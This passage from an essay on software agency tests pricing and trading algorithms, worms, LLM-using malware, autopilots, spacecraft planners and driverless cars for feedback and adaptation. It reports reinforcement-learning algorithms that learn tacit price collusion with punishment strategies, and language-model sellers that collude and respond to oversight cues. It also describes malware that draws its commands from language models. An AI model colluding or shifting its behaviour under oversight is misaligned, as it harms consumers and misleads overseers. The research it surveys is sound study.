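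4. It repeats this, usually picking the price with the highest value but sometimes picking at random. All its choices are random at the start, about 37% after 250,000 rounds and about 2% after a million.

The table has 3,375 entries, one for each of 15 prices in each of 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations. The algorithm updates only one entry per round, so it learns slowly.

With a production cost of 1, firms that compete in a single round charge about 1.47 and earn about 0.22 each. If they acted as one monopoly, they would charge about 1.93 and earn about 0.34 each. Calvano and colleagues measure where the algorithms end up between these two points:

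profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Across a wide range of learning settings, the average gain was between 70% and 90%. With a gain of 85%, each firm would earn about 0.32 per round.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, because the algorithms might have failed to learn that they could gain by undercutting each other. Economists reserve the term for high prices that firms maintain by rewarding cooperation and punishing price cuts. We can work out from the model why punishment matters. If both firms charge the monopoly price, one of them can cut its price to about 1.66 and earn a profit of 0.41 for a round, a gain of 0.07. If both then charge the competitive price for just one round, the firm that cut its price loses about 0.11, even after discounting, which is more than it gained.

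The algorithms learned to respond when a rival cuts its price by lowering their own, after which both gradually return to the earlier prices. Bigger cuts bring bigger punishments, according to the researchers' summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AIs Quickly Learn to Collude* (2019). In about half the runs of the main example, each algorithm learned the best possible response to the other's strategy along the path of prices they actually charged. The average loss from imperfect choices was only about 0.2%.

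Calvano and colleagues also tested cases where punishment couldn't work. Algorithms with no memory of past prices can't punish anyone, and these earned only slightly more than competitive firms would. When the researchers lowered the discount factor to 0.35, so that future losses counted for little, the profit gain fell from over 80% to 16%. The coarse set of prices could account for most of the remaining gain. This is good evidence that the high prices depended on what the algorithms had learned about later rounds.

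*Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, a follow-up by Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, tested Q-learning algorithms in a market where the cause of a price drop was harder to identify. The algorithms still learned to collude if they had enough time, but a random drop in demand could set off a price war even when neither had cheated. Nobody told the algorithms to collude, and they never made an agreement, which competition law usually requires. A Singapore court faced a related question when it had to decide whose knowledge counted in contracts made by trading software.

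### From prices to shares

*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey, reports that Dou, Goldstein and Ji found similar behaviour in simulated financial markets. Simulated traders that had private information and used reinforcement learning made collusive profits by reacting to that information less strongly than they would have under competition.

A simplified example shows why traders can earn more if they all buy less. Two traders know that a share priced at $100 is really worth $110, and every 100 shares they buy push the price up by $1. If they compete, each buys about 333 shares, the price rises to about $106.67, and each makes about $1,111. If each buys only 250 shares, the price rises only to $105 and each makes $1,250. Other investors lose out because the price reflects less of what the two traders know.

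Each trader could still earn more by buying more. If one buys 250 shares, the other can buy 375 and make about $1,406. According to the survey, Dou, Goldstein and Ji found two ways the algorithms came to avoid doing this. In some markets, they learned strategies that would punish a trader for buying more, as the pricing algorithms did. This happened only when prices were not too efficient and the traders' information advantage was not too large. In other markets, algorithms with similar learning methods made similar mistakes, which the survey calls "artificial stupidity". For example, a few unlucky losses early in training might lead both algorithms to avoid large trades permanently.

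A trading algorithm may avoid large trades because it expects punishment or because it mistakenly learned to avoid them. It is hard to tell which from its profits alone. An algorithm that expects punishment should trade more after retraining in a market where nobody can punish it, while one that learned by mistake might learn the same mistake again.

### Would it happen in a real market?

Calvano and colleagues' algorithms took an average of 850,000 rounds to settle at a typical setting. That would take more than 2,300 years for a shop that changed its prices once a day, and about 590 days for one that changed them every minute. Costs, customers and competitors would all change in that time. The researchers acknowledge that the time required remains an open issue, though they note that prices start to rise much earlier. A firm could train its algorithm in a simulation first, but what the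 algorithm learned would depend on how closely the simulated rivals resembled the real ones.

Newer methods have weakened this objection. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) used an algorithm that can choose any price instead of picking from a list, and found that it could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 rounds, or about 35 days at one price change a minute. In 36% of the simulations, the punishments were strong enough to make a one-round price cut unprofitable. In the rest, a firm could have gained from such a cut, so any high prices there may partly result from incomplete learning.

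The markets in these simulations are also very simple. Calvano and colleagues' main example has two identical firms and constant demand. They found less collusion with three or four firms, but it was still substantial, and it persisted when the firms differed or demand changed randomly. The review *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) warns that results can also depend on how researchers set up the available prices. In some of the experiments it covers, profits fell when the algorithms could choose from more finely spaced prices. It also suggests that the apparent punishments in one study were attempts to make an immediate profit by undercutting.

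*Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025) compares algorithms with people by having both set prices in the same market. With two firms, prices stayed the same or rose as more of them used algorithms. With three firms, algorithms weakened competition only if most firms used one and the human sellers were inexperienced. This suggests that algorithms threaten competition most in markets with few sellers, where people also find it easier to collude.

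Collusion would not require every firm to use a learning algorithm. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) discusses "adversarial collusion", in which one firm raises every firm's profits by exploiting regular patterns in its competitors' pricing software. Language models could also collude by talking to each other. The survey of market microstructure reports a 2025 experiment with simulated auctions in which direct communication made sellers more inclined to collude, and instructions about oversight or urgency changed their behaviour.

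Together, these results make it plausible that learning algorithms could keep prices high in a real market, especially one with few sellers and frequent price changes, but they don't show that any have done so. As Calvano and colleagues point out, firms rarely disclose how their pricing software works, and collusion is hard to detect from prices alone. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) looks for collusive behaviour among learning execution algorithms that trade in the same market.

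### Which trading algorithms pass the tests?

| Type of algorithm | Feedback test | Adaptation test, program alone | Adaptation test, with its creation process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule, reads only the clock | fails | fails | passes through its programmers |
| Fixed schedule, counts its sales | passes | fails | passes through its programmers |
| Follows market volume | passes | fails | passes through its programmers |
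| Market maker with a written rule | passes | fails | passes through its programmers |
| Learned policy, now frozen | passes | fails | passes through retraining |
| Learned policy, still learning | passes | depends on how much it experiments | passes |

The volume-following algorithm is the least clear case among those that pass the feedback test. Pushing up the market's volume doesn't help it sell 9% of that volume. On the stricter reading, which requires the effect to serve the goal, it therefore passes only because it also tracks how many contracts it has left. The market maker passes more easily, since it can bring its holdings back to zero only by changing them. A pricing algorithm that takes future profits into account also passes, because its price today affects what its rival charges tomorrow.

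None of the written rules passes the adaptation test by itself. Suppose other traders began to treat a market-making program's lower prices as a sign of bad news and sold to it. Its holdings would grow, and it would lower its prices again, attracting still more sellers. Its programmers would have to notice and write a different rule.

A fixed pricing policy can look as if it adapts. In tests reported in *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023), a trained algorithm lowered its price when its rival did, and generally raised it when its rival did. But a fixed policy can include both responses. To pass the adaptation test, the policy would have to change if, say, rivals stopped responding to price cuts. Calvano and colleagues' experiment with algorithms that had no memory suggests that retraining after such a change would produce a different policy, with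 prices near the competitive level. This evidence is imperfect because removing the memory changed the algorithms as well as the effects of their actions.

An algorithm that is still learning may also fail to adapt if it has almost stopped experimenting. Suppose two of Calvano and colleagues' algorithms have settled on a high price after two million rounds, and someone replaces one of them with a program that always charges that price. The remaining algorithm could now cut its price without retaliation. But it experiments less and less often, and will make only about 84 more random choices, spread over 15 prices, however long it runs, so it may never discover this. It would respond sooner if customers began to reject the high price, because it updates its estimate of that price's value every time it charges it.

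## Is self-spreading malware an agent?

Knight Capital owned the servers running its faulty program and still took about 45 minutes to stop it. A virus writer usually can't stop a virus once copies are running on other people's machines. Franklin and Graesser noted that agents moving around the internet might be impossible to recall. They also made computer viruses one of their three classes of software agents, alongside task-specific programs, such as the file-system caretaker Sumpy, and entertainment programs.

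They put all viruses in this class, but some self-spreading programs pass the feedback test and others fail it.

### Viruses, worms and living things

*Computer Viruses as Artificial Life* (Spafford, 1994) describes a virus as code that copies itself into other programs and runs when someone runs them. A worm is a separate program that travels between computers over a network and leaves other programs unchanged. A virus therefore depends on people to keep spreading. *Internet Quarantine*, by Moore, Shannon and colleagues, points out that worms usually spread far faster because they don't depend on people. Worms needn't be harmful. The first ones, which two Xerox researchers described in 1982, moved between workstations, freeing up file space and delivering mail.

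Spafford compared computer viruses with a list of nine properties of living things and found that they matched several. Viruses carry a description of themselves, as organisms do in their DNA, they multiply, and they keep working on many different machines. But a virus has no metabolism, because the computer would use just as much energy running a game, and it does not evolve, because programmers make the changes. Spafford concluded that viruses are not alive, and that nobody could make them so without drastically redefining "life".

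Most of this has no bearing on agency, since a thermostat isn't alive either. However, two of Spafford's objections do carry over.

The first is that the computer does the reproducing, not the virus's code. Spafford compares the code to the blueprints for a photocopier. Someone could build the machine and use it to copy the blueprints, but we wouldn't say that the blueprints had reproduced themselves. If this ruled out agency for viruses, it would rule it out for all software, because every program needs a computer to run it. It seems better to treat the running program, meaning the code together with the machine that executes it, as the candidate for agency, since an infected file does nothing if nobody opens it.

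Spafford's other objection is that whatever looks lifelike in a virus came from its programmer. For example, the DenZuk virus looked for copies of the Brain virus and overwrote them, and other viruses marked what they had infected so that further copies would not infect it again. Franklin and Graesser would not object to the programmer's role, since they accept goals that another agent designed in. But Spafford's objection anticipates the adaptation test, because when anti-virus software began to catch a virus, the virus stayed the same until a programmer changed it.

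The viruses that left marks have a good claim to pass the feedback test. The mark works like the "done" status that an RPA bot gives an invoice. The claim is stronger for viruses that stay in memory until the computer restarts than for those that run briefly each time their host program starts. A virus that copied itself into any program without checking anything would have a much weaker claim.

### A worm that checked first

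On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the internet, which connected about 60,000 computers at the time. Spafford's *The Internet Worm Incident* describes how the worm collected information about each computer it reached and the surrounding network, then used this to find other machines to infect.

According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), a ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, Morris wanted to show that network security was inadequate and wanted the worm to spread unnoticed. Several copies on one computer would slow it down and make the worm easier to notice, so the worm first checked whether the computer already had a copy. It copied itself to computers that reported no copy and usually skipped those that reported one. But Morris worried that programmers would protect their computers by making them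 falsely report a copy, so he had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it received that response.

Suppose that every computer within reach already has a copy of the worm, and that each copy checks 70 computers before a restart wipes it out. At a rate of one new copy for every seven checks, it will have made ten copies by then, and each of those will make ten more. The total stays steady only if each copy checks about seven computers before it is wiped out. Morris expected restarts, which typically happened every week or two, to limit the number of copies, but he had badly underestimated how often the worm would check.

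The Morris worm passes the feedback test. By infecting a computer, it changed the result of its next check for existing copies there, and that result affected what it did. It also passes on the stricter reading, because avoiding extra copies served its goal of staying unnoticed. It ignored one in seven results showing that a copy was already running, but otherwise it responded to feedback as a thermostat does.

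This feedback was too weak to control the worm. Computers crashed or froze at universities, military sites and medical research centres. Morris soon realized what was happening, and he and a friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm. But the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late.

The worm fails the adaptation test because it kept following the one-in-seven rule even when its copying was crashing the machines it needed to spread from. Morris would presumably have chosen a different number if he had known this would happen, so the worm passes only if we count its author as part of the system.

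### A worm that sensed nothing

The Slammer worm began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft database software for which a fix was already available. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the whole program was 376 bytes long, about the length of a few sentences. It picked an internet address at random, sent a copy of itself there and picked another. Unlike the earlier worm Code Red, Slammer didn't have to wait for each address to reply before going further, and during its early growth the average copy tried about 4,000 addresses a second.

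Slammer infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 machines in total. It carried no destructive code, but its traffic overloaded networks, which disabled cash machines and led airlines to cancel flights. Many sites were blocking the traffic within an hour, but by then almost all the vulnerable machines had been infected.

Slammer fails the feedback test because nothing a copy did came back to it as input. Each copy started its random-number generator with a number from the computer's clock and needed no information after that. It would have kept sending copies in the same way even if none had arrived. Because of mistakes in the generator, each copy cycled through only some of the internet's addresses. No copy could detect this, and the worm reached the other addresses only because different copies started with different numbers.

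Slammer's copies filled the network connections they were using, which slowed further sending. One could object that its actions therefore did affect its later behaviour, but the slowdown came only from the congestion. The program didn't read the state of the connection and reduce its sending in response.

Another possible objection is that we should treat all the copies as one system. Each machine this system infected left fewer to infect, so its past actions limited its future growth. But a forest fire also slows as it runs out of trees, so if this kind of feedback were enough to make something an agent, fires would be agents too.

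### Predicting the spread without goals

The fire comparison can be made more exact. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, modelled the spread of Code Red with the logistic equation:

da/dt = K a (1 − a)

Here a is the proportion of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected by time t, and da/dt is how fast a is growing. K is the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine finds and infects per unit of time at the start. The factor 1 − a is the chance that a vulnerable machine the worm reaches is still uninfected, so when half of the vulnerable machines are infected, half of the worm's hits on them cause no new infection.

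At the start, a is tiny and 1 − a is almost 1, so the equation becomes da/dt ≈ K a. This is exponential growth, in which a is multiplied by e^(Kt) after a time t. It has doubled when e^(Kt) = 2, so

K = ln 2 / doubling time

Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute. Each infected machine was therefore infecting about five others a minute (K = 0.693 / 8.5, or about 0.08 per second). Their report gives a rate of 7 a minute, but this is apparently the number of doublings per minute (60 / 8.5).

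We can check the figure against the way the worm worked. According to Moore and colleagues' paper on quarantine, a worm that picks addresses at random has

K = r × N / 2³²

where r is how many addresses each copy tries per second, N is the number of vulnerable machines, and 2³², about 4.3 billion, is the number of possible addresses. With r = 4,000 and N = 75,000, K comes to 0.07 per second. This is close to 0.08, particularly since 75,000 is a minimum.

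If Slammer had started on one machine and followed the equation, it would have infected half of the 75,000 machines in about 2 minutes 20 seconds and 90% in about 2 minutes 45 seconds. The equation fits the early data very well, but the worm then spread more slowly than the equation predicted because the networks couldn't carry any more of its traffic.

These formulas don't include the worm's purpose. K depends on how fast each copy sends, how many machines are vulnerable and how many addresses there are. Code Red's K was about 1.8 per hour when it first spread in July 2001, but only about 0.7 when the same code became active again on 1 August. Staniford and colleagues found the drop consistent with people having fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable systems in the meantime, so they could explain it without attributing less effort to the worm.

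By Dennett's standard, we have no more reason to say that Slammer wanted to spread than to say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground.

The equation can describe a population well whether or not its members pursue goals, so a good fit doesn't show that they lack them. Bacteria in a dish can also follow a logistic curve, and a bacterium meets Franklin and Graesser's definition of an agent.

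It also leaves out the effect of repeat infections, which Staniford and colleagues assume do nothing. Repeat infections brought computers down in 1988, and predicting that would have required knowing Morris's one-in-seven rule.

### A worm that looked for its target

A worm's purpose is much more useful for understanding Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010. Its makers, widely believed to be the United States and Israel, built it to damage centrifuges at Iran's uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz. The computers controlling the centrifuges were cut off from the internet, so the makers couldn't rely on sending the worm instructions once it was inside, and they wrote a description of the target into the program instead. Stuxnet spread to many thousands of computers but carried out its sabotage only where it found the right kind of industrial equipment in the right arrangement.

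Saying that Stuxnet was looking for particular centrifuges explains in a few words why it left nearly all the computers it reached undamaged, much as saying that a chess program wants to win explains its moves. A model of random spread might estimate how many computers the worm would reach, but it couldn't explain why so few were damaged.

But selecting a target isn't feedback, because the equipment Stuxnet found at one site didn't depend on what it had done at the previous one. Its behavior after reaching the right equipment more plausibly passes the feedback test, because Stuxnet then monitored the machinery and repeatedly interfered with it over a long period.

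Stuxnet fails the adaptation test. If running the centrifuges at the wrong speed had turned out not to damage them, the program would have kept doing it. Its makers could adapt it, and they did release more than one version, but a copy already inside the plant could only follow the plan it came with.

### Control, goals and adaptation

People often call malware autonomous, by which they may mean that no operator is steering it, that it steers itself towards a goal, or that it finds new methods when the old ones stop working. A program can have any one of these properties without the others.

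| System | Can anyone steer it once it is running? | Does it use feedback to pursue a goal? | Does it change its policy if its actions have different effects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | no | no | no |
| Morris worm | no | yes | no |
| Stuxnet | only where it can get online | probably | no |
| Thermostat | yes, with the dial | yes | no |
| Recommender that keeps retraining | yes | yes | yes, counting its training |

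Slammer had no operator after its release, and nobody has ever found its author. This made it hard to stop, but running without an operator isn't enough to make something an agent. Slammer may well have served its author's purpose, but only as a thrown stone serves the thrower's. By contrast, the recommender's owners can change it or switch it off whenever they like, yet it does better than any of the worms on the other two questions.

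Lack of control still matters to people who defend against malware. Moore and colleagues concluded from Slammer that defences against fast worms must be automatic, because administrators can't react in time. The same would apply to a fast worm that did pass the feedback test.

### Malware that consults a language model

All of these worms carried their instructions with them. In November 2025, the Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first malware it had found that uses a language model while running. Such malware sends the model a request and uses the response, for example by running it as a script. The group called this "still nascent", but also a significant step towards more autonomous and adaptive malware. One of the programs, PROMPTSTEAL, collects documents and data, and Google Cloud reports that a group backed by the Russian government had used it.

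Programs like this still seemed rare in the summer of 2026. In *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026*, McBroom (2026) examined 405 samples of malware that involved AI in some way for the security company Palo Alto Networks. Only 12 had turned up on computers running the company's protection software. The other 97% or so existed only in a public collection of suspicious files and in the closed environments where researchers test them. Most of the samples were demonstrations or security tests. The company can't see what happens on computers it doesn't protect, so the true number of attacks could be higher. But the 405 also included programs that only imitated an AI brand or were written with a model's help, so fewer than 405 would have consulted a model while running.

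By November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was describing attackers increasingly deploying autonomous systems made up of several AI agents. This trend is wider than malware that consults a model, since an attacker can run such a system on their own computers without putting a model's instructions into a self-spreading program.

According to Google Cloud, malware that uses a model can get its commands from the model instead of from a server that the attackers run. The attackers therefore don't have to direct each step, but Slammer's author didn't either. In one way the newer programs are less independent than Slammer, because they need responses from a model, and a company that provides one can refuse their requests. TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) describes a program that reduces this dependence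 by querying four models before it selects its next action.

The goal still comes from the attacker, who now writes some of it as a request in ordinary language. The larger change could be in adaptation, though this depends on how the program uses the model. If the program sends the same request on every computer and runs whatever script it receives, the scripts may differ each time, but the program would do the same thing even if they all failed. In the 1990s, Spafford described viruses that altered their own code from one copy to the next, and he didn't count this as evolution because what the viruses did stayed the same. Variation alone isn't adaptation, even when a model produces variations that no programmer planned.

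A program that sends the result of each action to the model and gets the next action from it has a much stronger claim to being an agent. If an action stopped having its usual effect, the model could use the result to suggest a different one, without anyone rewriting the program. None of the earlier worms could do this. To find out whether a particular program does, researchers would have to change the effect of one of its actions and see how it responds.

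## Are autopilots, spacecraft planners and driverless cars agents?

Long before anyone put a language model into malware, engineers were writing software that checks the result of each action before choosing the next. Control software needs this feedback because aircraft drift and wheels slip in ways that nobody can predict exactly. The thermostat, which passes the feedback test but fails the adaptation test, is about the simplest case. Some of the software that steers aircraft, spacecraft and cars does little more than a thermostat, but some of it plans hours ahead.

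### How a controller corrects an error

An autopilot that holds an aircraft's altitude keeps repeating three steps:

1. It reads the altitude.
2. It subtracts this from the set point, which is the altitude the pilot has chosen. The difference is the error.
3. It raises or lowers the nose to reduce the error, with a bigger correction for a bigger error.

Suppose the set point is 30,000 feet, the aircraft is at 29,900, and each correction removes a fifth of the error. The error falls from 100 feet to 80, then 64, then about 51. If a steady downdraft pushes it down 10 feet between corrections, the aircraft settles 50 feet too low, where each correction is 10 feet and only cancels the downdraft. Engineers solve this by adding a second term to the correction, based on the running total of past errors. That total grows while the aircraft is too low, so the correction grows until the error is gone.

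All of this depends on the altimeter. If it got stuck at 29,900 feet, the simple version of the autopilot would climb another 20 feet with every correction. After 100 corrections, the aircraft would be 2,000 feet higher, and the autopilot would still calculate an error of 100 feet.

A controller like this uses only present and past errors. A planner uses a model of what its actions do to compare sequences of actions before carrying any out. For example, if a spacecraft has to photograph an asteroid at noon and needs an hour to turn towards it, it must start turning at eleven. A controller told to point at the asteroid at noon would do nothing at eleven, because there is no error yet.

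### MCAS and the faulty sensor

On 29 October 2018 and 10 March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed shortly after take-off, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights, flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) had repeatedly pushed the nose down.

According to the FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, Boeing added this software because of the MAX's engines, which were larger than the previous 737's and mounted higher and farther forward. In some situations outside normal flight, such as near a stall, the engines made the pilot's control column feel lighter than regulations allow. MCAS compensated by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

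KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), from Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes how MCAS worked on the first aircraft, Lion Air Flight 610. A vane on the fuselage measured the angle of attack, roughly the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. If this angle passed a threshold while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS moved the stabilizer to push the nose down. Once the angle had fallen far enough, MCAS moved the stabilizer back. With a working sensor, this is a closed loop, because pushing the nose down lowers the reading that triggered the push. MCAS therefore passes the feedback test much as a thermostat does.

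The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. On Flight 610 it used the left one, which a repair shop had miscalibrated. Its readings differed from the right sensor's by about 21 degrees. The vane presumably still turned with the airflow, but the reading stayed above the threshold no matter how MCAS moved the nose.

The pilots could stop each push with switches on their control columns, but this also reset MCAS, which pushed again if the reading was still high five seconds later. It didn't account for how far the stabilizer had already moved. Boeing had assumed that pilots would use the switches to undo each push completely, and the Lion Air captain mostly did so until he handed control to the first officer. One eight-second push then moved the stabilizer from 5.4 to 3.4 on a scale where lower numbers mean more nose-down, and the first officer brought it back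 only to 3.6. Two more pushes of that size would have taken it to about zero, the end of the scale. The first officer eventually pulled on the column with up to 103 pounds of force, but the aircraft kept descending.

The fault therefore left one feedback loop in place, in which MCAS pushed the nose down, a pilot pressed and released the switch, and the release allowed MCAS to push again. This arguably still passes the feedback test on Franklin and Graesser's causal interpretation, because MCAS affected its own later input through the pilots. It fails on the stricter interpretation, which requires the effect to serve the system's goal, because nothing in the loop could lower the faulty sensor reading.

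The same aircraft had flown with the same sensor the day before. That crew cut the power to the stabilizer's motor. The nose went down again when the captain briefly restored the power, but the crew adjusted the stabilizer by hand and reached Jakarta safely. The captain didn't fully record what had happened, so neither the mechanics nor the next crew knew. KNKT lists the incomplete record among nine contributing factors, along with the faulty repair, the reliance on one sensor and the lack of guidance on MCAS in pilots' manuals and training.

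AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* reports that Ethiopia's investigators found a similar cause for the second crash. They said MCAS had repeatedly commanded the nose down because of an erroneous reading. The NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, agreed about the role of MCAS but said the evidence didn't support their finding that electrical problems had caused the bad reading.

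Boeing's revised software compares the two sensors, and MCAS ignores a reading that differs from the other by more than 5.5 degrees. It can push the nose down only once each time the angle gets too high, and never so far that the pilots can't control the aircraft with the column. These changes made MCAS much safer, but they didn't enable it to plan or learn, so it still has very little agency, as it did before the crashes. It was dangerous because Boeing had let it move the stabilizer repeatedly based on a single sensor's reading.

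### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

Controllers on the ground normally send a spacecraft a detailed list of commands with a time for each. In May 1999, NASA tried sending goals instead. In two runs that month, which together lasted little more than a day, a program called Remote Agent controlled Deep Space 1, a spacecraft built to test new technology. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999), in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, explain the reasoning. Operators on Earth don't know the exact conditions on the spacecraft, so they told the program what to achieve in a given period and let it work out the commands:

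1. A mission manager selected the goals for the next period, such as photographing certain asteroids or running the engine, and combined them with the expected state of the spacecraft.
2. A planner worked out which activities would meet these goals and when each should happen. It could drop low-priority goals that didn't fit.
3. An executive broke each activity down into commands, sent them and checked the results. If a task failed, it could try another method.
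4. A diagnosis program, Livingstone, compared the commands and the sensor data with a model of the spacecraft to infer what state each part was in. It could also recommend a repair.
5. If the executive couldn't rescue the plan, it tried to put the spacecraft into a safe state and requested a new plan.

The team tested this with simulated faults that the software could not distinguish from real ones. In one, the planner had scheduled the camera to be switched off, but the switch appeared to be stuck on. The plan failed, and the planner produced another that left the camera running. The team prepared other faults, including a thruster valve stuck closed and a communication failure between the spacecraft's components.

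The experiment also included an unplanned test. Soon after it began, the team noticed that the planner was searching for its first plan differently than it had on the ground. The file of asteroid goals on the spacecraft turned out to differ from the one they had tested with. The planner still found a correct plan for the new goals.

The next morning, Remote Agent failed to turn off the engine when it should have. Two parts of the executive were each waiting for a signal from the other, which is called a deadlock. This could happen only if the wrong part ran first, which it had never done in thousands of earlier chances on the ground. The spacecraft was healthy, and the team stopped the experiment with about 70% of its objectives complete. Overnight they designed and tested a six-hour run to cover the rest, and it succeeded that Friday. They had also written a fix for the deadlock, but the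 mission's managers decided not to send it because the team hadn't had time to test it properly and the deadlock was unlikely to happen again in six hours.

During the deadlock, Remote Agent was briefly like MCAS with its faulty sensor, because nothing that happened to the spacecraft could change what it did about the engine. The consequences were much milder, partly because running the engine for longer did no harm and partly because the team had prepared a way to shut Remote Agent off completely with a single command, from the ground or from the spacecraft's own fault protection. The Lion Air pilots could also have cut MCAS off, but their manuals gave them no guidance on the system, and they were trying to diagnose it while the aircraft was losing height.

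When it worked, Remote Agent passed the feedback test on either reading, because it checked whether its actions had moved it closer to its goals and used the result to decide what to do next.

### Who steers Perseverance?

A radio signal takes about twenty minutes to reach a Mars rover, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, so nobody on Earth can steer one in real time. People and software share the work instead. For NASA's Perseverance, human planners usually study images of the terrain and choose waypoints, generally no more than 100 metres apart. They can also mark areas the rover must avoid. The rover's navigation software then maps the ground ahead with pairs of cameras, chooses a path around obstacles and compares successive images to measure how far the rover has actually moved.

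*Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the 42 km that the Perseverance rover had driven by 11 December 2025. The rover covered 75% of the distance in its standard autonomous mode, in which it steers around obstacles, and another 23% by following a path that people had sent. Yet the same paper says that over 90% of the driving was autonomous, and collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026) also gives more than 90% for driving in which the rover assessed the terrain itself. The higher figure may include drives on which the rover analysed the ground but didn't choose its path. The 75% figure is the better measure of how much the rover steers for itself.

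On its longest day, in June 2025, the rover drove 412 metres and steered itself for 403 of them. In October 2026 its total distance passed 45.2 km, which NASA (2026) calls the farthest that any vehicle has driven on another world.

On 8 and 10 December 2025, a language model did part of the human planners' job for the Perseverance rover. According to *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), from JPL, the NASA laboratory that operates the rover, the team gave Anthropic's Claude the images and slope data that human planners use. The model identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and laid out a path with waypoints. Engineers tested the commands on a virtual copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables, before sending them to Mars. The rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second.

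These were the first drives on another planet for which a language model chose the waypoints, but software had long been planning parts of missions. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (June 1999) announced that artificial intelligence could operate a spacecraft.

The language model was also less of an agent in these drives than the rover's older software. The model planned a route on Earth, and the rover followed it on Mars. The navigation software passes the feedback test because it could detect a rock that the orbital images had missed and choose another way round it. The model could do neither, so it fails the test if we consider each drive separately. It would pass if the team gave it the results of one drive when asking it to plan the next, but JPL's account doesn't mention this. The same model would do much better on the test if it ran in a loop with tools, just as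 the bot that polls a queue does better than the one that a clerk runs once.

### A data centre that learns to cool itself

Remote Agent's engineers wrote its model of the spacecraft by hand, while Google's system for cooling data centres learned its model from records of how the buildings had behaved. Learning from records is useful because a data centre has many pumps, chillers and cooling towers that affect each other, and the best settings depend on the weather and the computers' workload.

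In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind reported that their machine-learning system had cut the energy used to cool Google's data centres by up to 40%. At that stage the system made recommendations, and people decided whether to carry them out. By 2018, it was controlling the cooling equipment directly. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, and its neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect future energy use. It then chose the settings predicted to use the least energy within safety limits. A separate local control system checked the settings before applying them, and the operators could take back control at any time.

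Google reported that direct control saved an average of about 30% of cooling energy, up from about 12% at the start, and said the improvement came from training on more data. If cooling took a tenth of a data centre's electricity, a 30% saving would reduce its total electricity use by 3%.

The system passes the feedback test, and it would have passed even when operators adjusted the controls themselves. Its recommendations changed the temperatures it later read, as long as the operators usually followed them. Direct control made the system more autonomous by removing the operators from the loop.

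### Driverless cars and their remote staff

A driverless car combines a planner with controllers. Its software uses cameras and other sensors to locate nearby vehicles and people, predicts where they will go, and chooses a path. Controllers turn the wheel and adjust the speed to keep the car on that path. The software repeats this process several times a second because other people on the road respond to what the car does. If the car edges towards a gap in the next lane, for example, another driver may slow down to let it in or speed up to keep it out. Either response changes what the car should do next, so the car clearly passes the feedback test.

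In 2026, Waymo's cars carry paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat in several US cities, including Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. When the software can't determine something, such as whether cones have closed a lane, it can send images and a question to remote staff. They answer or suggest a route, but according to Waymo, they don't steer, and the car's software remains responsible for driving safely.

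During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless cars couldn't always continue without help from staff, even though the staff were doing little of the driving. Waymo said that its cars treated dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes asked staff to confirm. So many lights went out at once that the requests piled up, and some cars stood waiting in junctions.

Even a sophisticated driving system can make the kind of mistake MCAS made. In October 2023, a car driven by a person hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. But its software wrongly classified the crash as a collision with the side of the car, so it pulled over as its rules required, dragging her about 20 feet. The car had far more sensors than MCAS and could plan, but it still applied a reasonable rule to a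 situation it had misidentified.

### What the driving levels measure

People often describe driverless cars using six levels defined by SAE International, an association of engineers. The levels classify who does each part of the driving, and under which conditions:

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over if something goes wrong | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | person | person | person | – |
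| 1 | system does one of the two | person | person | limited conditions |
| 2 | system | person | person | limited conditions |
| 3 | system | system | person, when asked | limited conditions |
| 4 | system | system | system | limited conditions |
| 5 | system | system | system | wherever a person could drive |

The conditions may include certain streets, speeds or kinds of weather. A shuttle that drives round a car park at walking pace and stops whenever something is in front of it could be Level 4 if nobody has to watch it or take over. A car that can handle busy city streets in most of a country, such as one running Tesla's supervised driving system, has software with a much harder task, but it is Level 2 if its driver has to supervise it.

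A company could move a car from Level 2 to Level 4 without changing its driving policy, if it took responsibility for dealing with failures and the car could reach a safe stop by itself. SAE warns that a higher level doesn't imply better or more sophisticated technology. Drivers can use the levels to know when they have to pay attention, but the levels don't measure how far the car counts as an agent.

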